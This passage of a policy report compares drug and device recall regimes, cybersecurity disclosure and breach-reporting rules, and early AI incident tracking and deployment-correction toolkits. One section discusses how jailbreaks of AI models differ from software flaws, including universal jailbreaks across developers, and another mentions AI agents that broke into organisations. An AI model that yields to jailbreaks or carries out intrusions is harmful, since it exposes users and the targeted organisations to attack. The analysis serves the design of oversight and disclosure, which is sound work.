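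The FDA gives the company a chance to consult with the agency, then orders it to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing or a written review, and the FDA can extend the order to a recall only after giving it that opportunity. The FDA must respond within 30 working days to a request to end the order, according to FindLaw's *Termination of a cease distribution and notification or mandatory recall order*. The agency can therefore take the most urgent protective step before a hearing and leave the more expensive work of retrieving devices until afterward.

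The phrase "more likely than not" is hard to apply because the definition doesn't specify whether the probability is for one patient or for all of them. If a device seriously injures 1 user in 1,000, it probably won't injure any particular patient, but among 3,000 patients there is a 95% chance of at least one injury. The definition would also be a poor test for an AI model with a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, because that probability is too low to meet it on either reading, however many people might die.

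The FDA has ordered only four device recalls since it gained the power in 1990, and none since 1992. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them formally voluntary. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of cases. The threat of an order may encourage them to cooperate, although fear of lawsuits and lost customers would do that too. Voluntary action can be slow. In November 2022 the FDA sent one manufacturer a warning letter asking it to remove unapproved diagnostic devices. The recall didn't begin until August 2023, after the FDA formally requested it.

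Ending recalls is also slow. The FDA is supposed to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, once the agency is satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. It missed that target for 74% of the recalls it closed, and officials told GAO that they lacked staff. For Class I recalls, this last stage took an average of 263 working days. Industry representatives warned that patients may avoid a device and choose a less helpful treatment because its recall still appears to be open. A procedure for AI models would need both conditions for lifting a restriction and staff to check whether they have been met.

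### Natalizumab, 2004 to 2006

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain and substantially reduces relapses. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 23 November 2004, based on one-year results from two trials. By then about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more, according to Russell Katz of the FDA's neurology division, and nobody had recognised a case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection.

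The trials were too small to rule out PML. If natalizumab caused PML in 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no cases among 1,100 patients (0.999^1,100).

According to an FDA statement carried by Medindia, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, gave the FDA preliminary information about two cases on 18 February 2005. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years in a trial, together with another MS drug, interferon beta-1a. One of them had died. Ten days later Biogen Idec and its partner Elan voluntarily suspended sales and stopped giving the drug in trials. The FDA also placed the trials on hold.

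Natalizumab was a useful drug, but two cases of PML led to its suspension. Although the FDA accepted that they didn't prove the drug was the cause, PML was not known to occur in people with MS, so even two cases were hard to explain as coincidence. Two heart attacks would have been much weaker evidence because heart attacks are common. The FDA also feared that other patients had early, undetected infections that further doses could worsen.

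A third case, which the companies confirmed on 30 March 2005, came from an old trial. A 60-year-old man with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, had become severely confused in July 2003 after eight doses of natalizumab. His doctors attributed his death to a brain tumour. When investigators re-examined the case after the suspension, they found PML, and his stored blood samples showed that the virus that causes it had been multiplying before he fell ill. He had not been taking interferon with natalizumab, which weakened the hope that only the combination was dangerous. The evidence had existed more than a year before the drug was approved, and investigators could recover it only because someone had kept the samples.

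The next task was to find out whether other patients had PML. A committee of three outside specialists judged the suspected cases. It had its own charter and could meet with or without the companies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Anti-inflammatory drug's potentially deadly side effect found to be rare* (2006). The companies supported the examinations and brain scans and supplied some laboratory materials.

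Of the 3,417 trial patients who had recently taken natalizumab, 3,116 (91%) came for examination. Doctors referred 44 with worrying symptoms, scans or blood tests to the committee, which confirmed no new cases. *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), an announcement by the US National Institutes of Health, put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 17.9 months of treatment. The estimate was rough because it rested on only three cases, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The researchers cautioned that they didn't know the risk of longer treatment.

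The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006 and consulted its advisory committee of outside experts in March. The committee recommended that every patient should register and have regular checks. On 5 June 2006, about 15 months after the suspension, the FDA approved the drug's return under these conditions, which FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* and FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* describe:

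- Doctors should generally prescribe it only to patients with relapsing MS for whom other treatments had failed or caused intolerable side effects, and without other drugs that alter the immune system.
- Every prescriber, pharmacy, infusion centre and patient had to register.
- Patients had a brain scan before treatment, so that doctors could later distinguish PML from MS.
- Staff went through a checklist before each infusion, and the prescriber decided every six months whether treatment should continue.
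- Biogen Idec had to report each confirmed case of PML to the FDA within 15 days and evaluate the whole programme every three months in the first year, then less often.

The packaging information also carried a boxed warning. These measures limited the drug to people with more to gain from it and gave doctors a better chance of stopping treatment early, but they did not prevent or cure PML. FDAnews (2006) reported that an FDA official described the drug's return as a rare decision and acknowledged that more patients would die. Returning the drug was defensible for patients who faced serious disability and had no good alternative, provided they understood the danger.

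The risk was higher than first estimated. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives 42 cases by March 2010, 372 by June 2013 and 566 by June 2015, or about 4 per 1,000 patients. Longer treatment explains at least part of the difference, because the risk rises after about two years. The first estimate may have been accurate for the period it covered, but it understated the risk for patients who stayed on the drug.

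Doctors later learned to separate patients by risk, using a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML. According to *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, the estimated risk is 0.07 per 1,000 for people without the antibodies. For people with them, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Doctors could not do this in 2005, so suspending the drug for everyone was easier to justify then than it would be now.

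### How much harm goes unreported

The first two natalizumab patients were in a trial, where doctors watched them closely. In ordinary practice, most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found through intensive monitoring with those that had reached a reporting scheme. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

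Under-reporting of serious reactions was somewhat lower in general practice, where the median was 80%, but not in hospitals, where it was 95%. The studies used very different methods, so analysts cannot use 94% as a constant to calculate the true number of reactions.

Later estimates of how many reactions are reported also vary. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review from 2022, cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 38% of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported suspected reactions. This survey probably understates under-reporting, since people who don't recognise a reaction don't know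 they failed to report it.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Legal protection like that given to pilots would therefore solve only part of the problem. A doctor who thinks a reaction is too minor or too uncertain to report needs training and a short reporting form more than immunity.

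As with pilots' reports, underreporting makes a hazard harder to measure more than it makes it harder to find. If doctors report 6% of every kind of reaction, the proportional reporting ratio is about the same as if they reported them all, though a rare reaction may produce too few reports for anyone to notice. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors report some reactions more readily than others, for example after a public warning.

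### Reports on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's public database of device reports also covers devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on such devices and judged that 108 (25%) described a problem that may have been related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety.

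A reporting system designed for devices that break, such as pumps, is a poor fit for software that makes mistakes while working normally. If a program misses a tumour, the hospital may not find out for months, and a doctor who also missed it may not blame the program. The program may also be less accurate for one group of patients than for another, which investigators can't detect from a single report. A useful report would have to include the software version, the scan and the program's output, so that investigators could try to reproduce the mistake.

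## How cybersecurity discloses flaws and reports breaches, 1988 to 2026

Unlike a warning about a medicine, a warning about a software flaw can increase the danger, because an attacker can use the description to break into computers that still have the flaw. Security researchers and software makers have argued for decades about whom to tell and when. People who propose ways of reporting flaws in AI models often start from the procedures that resulted.

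### From private report to publication

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled perhaps a tenth of the machines on the internet. The people fighting it had no central place to exchange information. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It also collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the vendors, the companies or projects responsible for the software.

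The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, goes as follows:

1. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. Both sides keep the details secret for a period called the embargo.
4. The vendor writes a fix, tests it and releases it to users.
5. The researcher or the vendor publishes an explanation of the flaw, so that users know why they should install the fix.

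If a vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to step in. Its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the vendor, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

In its early years, CERT/CC often waited for a fix before publishing a flaw. Some researchers thought this let vendors ignore flaws indefinitely, so they posted full details on public mailing lists. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise: it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It made exceptions for flaws that attackers were already using, especially serious or trivial threats, and flaws that could be fixed only by changing a technical standard (CERT/CC, 2000).

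Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he accepted that CERT/CC would have faced criticism whatever it chose. CERT/CC still uses the 45-day rule and now counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot extend the deadline by not replying.

### Why researchers set a fixed deadline

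Google's Project Zero team has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

Project Zero has adjusted its disclosure rules several times. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team angered Apple and Microsoft by publishing flaws they had not yet fixed, and then added a 14-day extension for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within that time. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July in which the team names the vendor, product and deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Companies that build the product into their own then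 know that a fix may be coming.

Google Project Zero (2019) gives two main reasons for a fixed disclosure deadline. Attackers sometimes find the same flaw independently, so keeping it secret may hide it only from the people at risk. A vendor that controls the timetable also has little incentive to hurry. Google's researchers had worked without deadlines for more than a decade, during which many flaws took over six months to fix and some were never fixed.

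By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in the team's records before the deadline, including any extensions. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since extensions became available, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the 14-day extension. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often.

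These are Google's own figures and have no comparison group. Vendors were probably taking security more seriously over those years anyway. The team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from making other researchers wait. Deadlines probably speed up fixes, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

The team argues that publishing a flaw that has no fix is reasonable because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. It has extended its deadline for publishing for 10 of 2,103 flaws. Four of these were in Samsung modems, and the team kept them secret for 136 to 174 days because it thought attackers could quickly turn the details into a reliable attack.

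### Names, scores and the flaws attackers use

Before 1999, two security companies could discuss the same flaw under different names without realising it. MITRE, a US non-profit, solved this with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw an identifier. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites used. Anyone on the internet could repeatedly retrieve up to 64 kilobytes of an affected server's memory per request, which sometimes included passwords or secret keys.

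The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst chooses from a short menu of answers about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed value. For Heartbleed, version 3.1 of the system gives:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)) ≈ 3.60

The four values in the exploitability formula mean the attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account on the server (0.85) and needs no mistake by a user (0.85). In the impact formula, 0.56 stands for a serious loss of confidentiality, and the zeros mean the attacker can't use the flaw to change data or stop the service. The sum of the two results, rounded up, is a score of 7.5, which counts as high but not critical.

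Under the version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in use in 2014, Heartbleed scored 5.0, or medium, although it was an emergency for much of the internet. The base score doesn't include how many organisations run the software or whether anyone is attacking them. A security team that fixes flaws in order of score may spend weeks on severe ones that no attacker has used, while an attacker gets in through a medium one.

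In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix them by set dates. Organisations fall behind even with this shorter list. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

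CISA replaced the order in June 2026, partly because AI was helping attackers exploit new flaws sooner. Agencies must now consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control the attacker would gain. They must fix the most urgent flaws within three days. CyberScoop describes these as flaws that meet all four criteria, while Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the threshold at three. A flaw gets onto the list only after somebody has been attacked, so if three criteria are enough, an agency may have to act before there is a first victim.

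At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and about 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. The agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair, because a patch generally doesn't remove one who is already inside (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

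### The incident life cycle

Once someone has broken in, fixing the flaw is only part of the work. The standard US guide to the rest is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which dates from 2004. Its second revision, from 2012, divided the work into four phases:

- preparation;
- detection and analysis;
- containment, eradication and recovery;
- post-incident activity.

A team that found malicious software on a server, for instance, would disconnect the server, delete the software, reset the stolen passwords and restore the data from a clean backup. If it then found a second infected machine, it would return to analysis. After the incident, the team would meet to discuss what had gone wrong.

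NIST published the third revision, by Nelson and colleagues, in April 2025. It replaces the old guide's structure with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Governing, identifying and protecting prepare an organisation for incidents, while detecting, responding and recovering deal with them when they happen. The structure changed because incidents had become frequent and recovery could take months. An organisation that waited until an incident was over to learn from it might be attacked again first, so the revision recommends making improvements as soon as someone sees the need. It also contains less step-by-step instruction than the old guide, which is a loss for a small organisation without its own specialists.

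The old phases depend on responders being able to remove the cause and restore a clean copy. An AI model often has no clean copy, because last month's version may have the same dangerous ability in its weights. NIST has acknowledged that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture" when applied to AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering adding two parts to the guide, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction, alongside its separate 2026 practices for AI agents. It has set no dates for these additions.

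### What starts the clock after a breach

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but laws increasingly require companies to report breaches. The table compares four sets of rules. By November 2026, all their reporting duties had taken effect except the one in the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| Rule | Who reports what, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
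|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors report significant incidents to a national authority or response team | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | Early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month after the fuller notice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products report severe security incidents and flaws under attack to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The maker becomes aware of the incident or the attacks | Early warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72 hours; final report a month after the fuller notice for an incident, or 14 days after a remedy is available for a flaw |
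| US CIRCIA rule, pending | Critical infrastructure organisations report substantial incidents to CISA | The organisation reasonably believes that the incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| US CIRCIA rule, pending | The same organisations report ransom payments to CISA | The organisation pays | 24 hours |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies listed on US stock markets disclose material incidents to the public | The company determines that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days |

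Suppose an engineer notices strange traffic on Tuesday, investigators confirm on Thursday that hackers have taken customer data, and the company's lawyers decide two weeks later that the theft is material. The European and CIRCIA clocks would probably start by Thursday, but the SEC clock would start only when the lawyers decide. To prevent abuse, the SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but a company still has more control over this clock than a device maker has over the FDA's, which can start as soon as any employee knows of a problem.

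The later start is easier to defend for the SEC than it would be for a safety regulator. Investors need to know whether the breach affects the company's value, which may take time to work out. CISA wants to warn other likely victims, so an incomplete report on the third day is more useful to it than a complete one a month later. The two EU laws provide for both by letting companies send a short warning first and add details as they learn them.

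The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report some flaws as well as breaches. A manufacturer must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting even if its own systems have not been breached, and usually before it has a fix. The resulting collection of unfixed flaws is a tempting target for spies, so the authorities that hold the reports need to protect them at least as well as the manufacturers did.

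Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022. In April 2024, CISA published a draft of the rule that would implement the law, but it missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. It will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

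CISA estimated that its draft rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. They would have to report only incidents that "actually" jeopardised information or systems, not near misses. The 2022 law also lets CISA subpoena an organisation that fails to report, and it bars the use of those reports in court. Claimants can still look for the underlying facts elsewhere, as they can after air accidents.

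### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2021 to 2025

The government learns from each breach report what happened to one company. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a board to investigate the most important attacks and publish lessons for everyone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, began work inside the Department of Homeland Security in February 2022.

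The Cyber Safety Review Board had a purpose similar to the NTSB's but weaker powers. Its members were government officials and private experts who kept their other jobs, and the Department of Homeland Security could dismiss them. They could ask companies for documents and interviews but couldn't compel anyone to provide them. The board also didn't fully control which cases it reviewed. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software update, but it never published a review of that case. Instead it examined a flaw called Log4Shell, then the hacking group Lapsus$, then Microsoft.

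The US Cyber Safety Review Board's most important review covered a breach of Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They forged login credentials with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it was paying for more detailed logs.

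The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also described Microsoft's delay in correcting a misleading public explanation. In September 2023 the company had announced that the hackers probably got the key from a file saved after a system crash. Microsoft told the board in November that this was inaccurate, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside reviewer, Microsoft might have left the wrong explanation uncorrected for much longer.

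Microsoft had cooperated fully, so the board could learn so much without a subpoena. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the US government and had good reason to help. A company with less to lose could have refused, or handed over only the documents that made it look careful, and the board could not have legally forced it to do more. The board would probably have had the most trouble with the companies that most needed a review.

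The board members' lack of secure tenure caused the more immediate damage. In late 2024 the board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that on 20 January 2025 the acting head of the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

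Senator Ron Wyden called the decision to dismiss the board a gift to the Chinese spies. Brian Harrell, a former official in the same department, said that new administrations commonly replace such advisers, according to Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Harrell may be right about advisers in general, but people are harder to replace in the middle of an investigation than when they only give opinions. One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle how it worked. A former member, Katie Moussouris, expected any successors to start almost from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In May 2025 four senators asked the department to re-establish the board.

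Senator Ed Markey proposed a stronger investigative board in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Senate would confirm the board's five members to five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, but it would not assign legal fault. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

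Fixed terms protect board members less than they appear to. President Trump removed an NTSB member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. But the NTSB's other members and permanent staff continued their investigations, while the cyber board lost all its members in one day. A review body for AI would need its own staff and budget at least as much as long terms for its leaders.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

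Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue that AI developers should borrow from cybersecurity, especially its practice of using several layers of defence in case one fails. The advice is sound, but coordinated disclosure relies on features of software that AI models only partly share.

The most important difference between software flaws and jailbreaks is that a vendor can usually say when it has fixed a software flaw. The Heartbleed patch made servers check the length of each request, and after that the malicious request failed every time. A developer that responds to a jailbreak by adding a filter or training the model further mostly makes the jailbreak less likely to work. If a jailbreak that worked once in 5 attempts now works once in 100, the attacker needs 20 times as many attempts on average, which gives the developer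 more chances to notice and close the account. But the jailbreak can still work, so a disclosure policy would have to define a fix as a success rate below an agreed level in an agreed test. Google Project Zero has seen software patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, but engineers can at least check whether the original attack still works.

The argument that publication does little harm is also weaker for jailbreaks. A skilled attacker must still do much more work to exploit a typical Project Zero report, whereas a jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chat window. The Samsung modem flaws are a closer comparison, because the team waited longer to publish them on the grounds that an attack would have been easy to build. However, AI developers who host their own models can update them for every user at once, so they don't need to allow 30 days for installation.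 They can't do this for weights that users have downloaded.

Embargoes become much harder when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Project Zero faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors from several manufacturers, which it kept secret for 216 days instead of its usual 90. By default the team refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has found that wider sharing leads to leaks and slower fixes. But a researcher who reports a universal jailbreak to only one developer leaves the others exposed, while telling them all requires trusting every recipient and may mean waiting for the slowest. Developers would need a coordinator they all trust, as vendors have in CERT/CC. According to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directed the US Treasury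 to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding flaws and distributing patches. However, a jailbreak that works on several models may have no single patch to distribute.

The way flaws are named and scored also needs rethinking for AI models. A CVE entry identifies a product and the affected versions, while a jailbreak may be a general trick with thousands of possible wordings, and two researchers may disagree about whether they have found the same one. CVSS has no input for how often an attack works or for what a user could do with the answer, and a separate severity scale for jailbreaks emerged around the Claude Fable 5 case in 2026. The public list of CVE entries may also be a poor model. Ee and colleagues suggest restricting access to databases of ways to misuse AI, because such a database could help attackers. Restricting access would protect the public from some attackers but hide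 useful warnings from smaller developers without access.

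## The first AI proposals and the first withdrawals of models, 2020 to early 2026

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, set up the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. Its editors collect news reports of harm involving AI, group those about the same event and give each event a number, an idea borrowed from the CVE list of software flaws. Incident 149, for example, is the failure of an algorithm that the property company Zillow used to buy and sell houses. Much of the research on AI incidents still depends on the database.

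### What a record built from news reports can show

Like the pilots' reports to NASA, the AI Incident Database is better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at measuring how common it is. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave the total as 1,140 incidents in 2025, and it had reached 1,597 by 27 July 2026. AI may have caused more harm over that period, but more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about it. The total also depends on the counting method. The OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, enough to match the database's 1,140 incidents in less than four months.

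Journalists rarely hear about a failure that a company noticed and repaired internally. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the database also leaves out near misses and flaws that nobody has exploited. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and concluded that AI developers and users report too few such incidents.

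Even a well-reported incident may have no identifiable company behind it. The database lists only individuals or vague groups for 398 of its 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026.

### Four incidents out of 307

Companies listed on the US stock market must tell investors about material events, so their filings might contain what the newspapers miss. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, instead tested whether incidents already in the news appear in the filings. They kept the 307 of the 1,389 incidents that they could confidently match to a US-listed company. These involved 21 companies, including Alphabet (86 incidents), Meta (81), Tesla (36) and Microsoft (35).

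For each incident, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports from the next 12 months, along with its Form 8-K filings, which announce important events between those reports. They then classified the incident by the most specific disclosure they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable account of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident itself | 3 | 1.0% |
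| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Zillow accounted for one of the four, because closing its home-buying business cost it about $304 million. General Motors accounted for two, one of which involved a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving taxi company. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. The sample also contained 57 errors by generative AI and 70 cases of misinformation or other harmful content, and the filings gave no specifics about any of them. Companies apparently disclose an AI incident when it costs a lot of money or ends up in court, although seven cases are too few to prove this.

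General warnings have become common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. But these warnings are a poor guide to what has gone wrong, because they matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a carmaker whose driver-assistance software had caused a crash might mention the software only as a privacy risk.

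The count of four could be slightly wrong. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the lawsuit category, and Chincholikar and Chawla later decided that one of them, about General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver programme, belonged with the four. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no disclosure that their searches had missed. The searches could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of those 300 incidents, but even then fewer than a tenth of all 307 would have had a specific disclosure.

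Of the 42 incidents that the study rated severe, only two led to any specific disclosure, which shows that securities law can't serve as a reporting system for AI safety. It doesn't show that the companies broke the law. A false answer from a chatbot seldom changes what Alphabet is worth, and the US had no general duty to report AI incidents to investors. The study also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it didn't search press releases or company blogs.

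### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy became the first Western country to restrict ChatGPT. On 20 March a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

Besides the bug, the authority objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, produced false statements about real people, and didn't check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

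OpenAI blocked users in Italy. On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order:

- By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training.
- By the same date, it had to let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT. They also had to be able to get false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.
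- When the service returned, it had to ask Italian users to confirm their age.
- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign in the Italian media.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for proper age verification, to be working by 30 September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. The authority had published exact conditions with dates, which many later restrictions on AI lacked. It also let the service resume before OpenAI had met all the conditions.

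It is more doubtful that a complete stop was proportionate in the first place. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and blocking Italian users didn't affect the data it had already used for training. The block did protect children and prevent OpenAI from collecting more data. But the authority was willing to let the service run while it waited until September for age verification, so it could perhaps have set deadlines for the other problems without a suspension. However, OpenAI might have moved much more slowly if it hadn't lost a whole country's users.

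The authority could act so quickly because an existing law already covered the problem. A data-protection order would have been little use if the danger had been that the model could help people make weapons.

### The Deployment Corrections toolkit

Five months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, O'Brien and colleagues published a plan for what developers should do when a model proves dangerous after release. They cited OpenAI's block in Italy as a sign that companies already had some of the tools it required. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic posts, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it generated false information. Hardly anyone depended on either model, but O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw one that thousands of businesses had built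 into their products.

Each of their five kinds of restriction covers several options.

| Restriction | Options |
|---|---|
| By user | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| By frequency | Cap the number of prompts, of users, of applications built on the model, or of the model's requests to other software |
| By feature | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, stop customers from training it further, or limit its ability to set its own sub-goals |
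| By use case | Ban high-stakes uses, offer a narrower version, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these, for instance by letting outside auditors keep the full model while everyone else gets a version without web access.

The toolkit comes with a four-stage process, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from the 2012 version of NIST's guide to computer security incidents. The process starts with a threat model, which describes how a particular weakness could lead to a catastrophe. The developer uses it to set the thresholds for action and writes a plan that names who decides. The developer also agrees on fallbacks with customers, so that an emergency service, for example, can switch to an older model, ordinary software or human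 staff. Customer contracts should exempt safety restrictions from any guarantee of uninterrupted service, because otherwise the developer would have a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early.

In the second stage, the developer watches for trouble through repeated tests, automatic monitoring, user complaints and the news. In the third, it alerts the authorities and other developers, contains the danger and works on a repair. In the last, it restores service and holds an after-action review. The review should establish what caused the incident and why the threat model failed to predict it, and the developer uses the findings in the next threat model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting auditors or even competitors to take part, since competitors know the technology.

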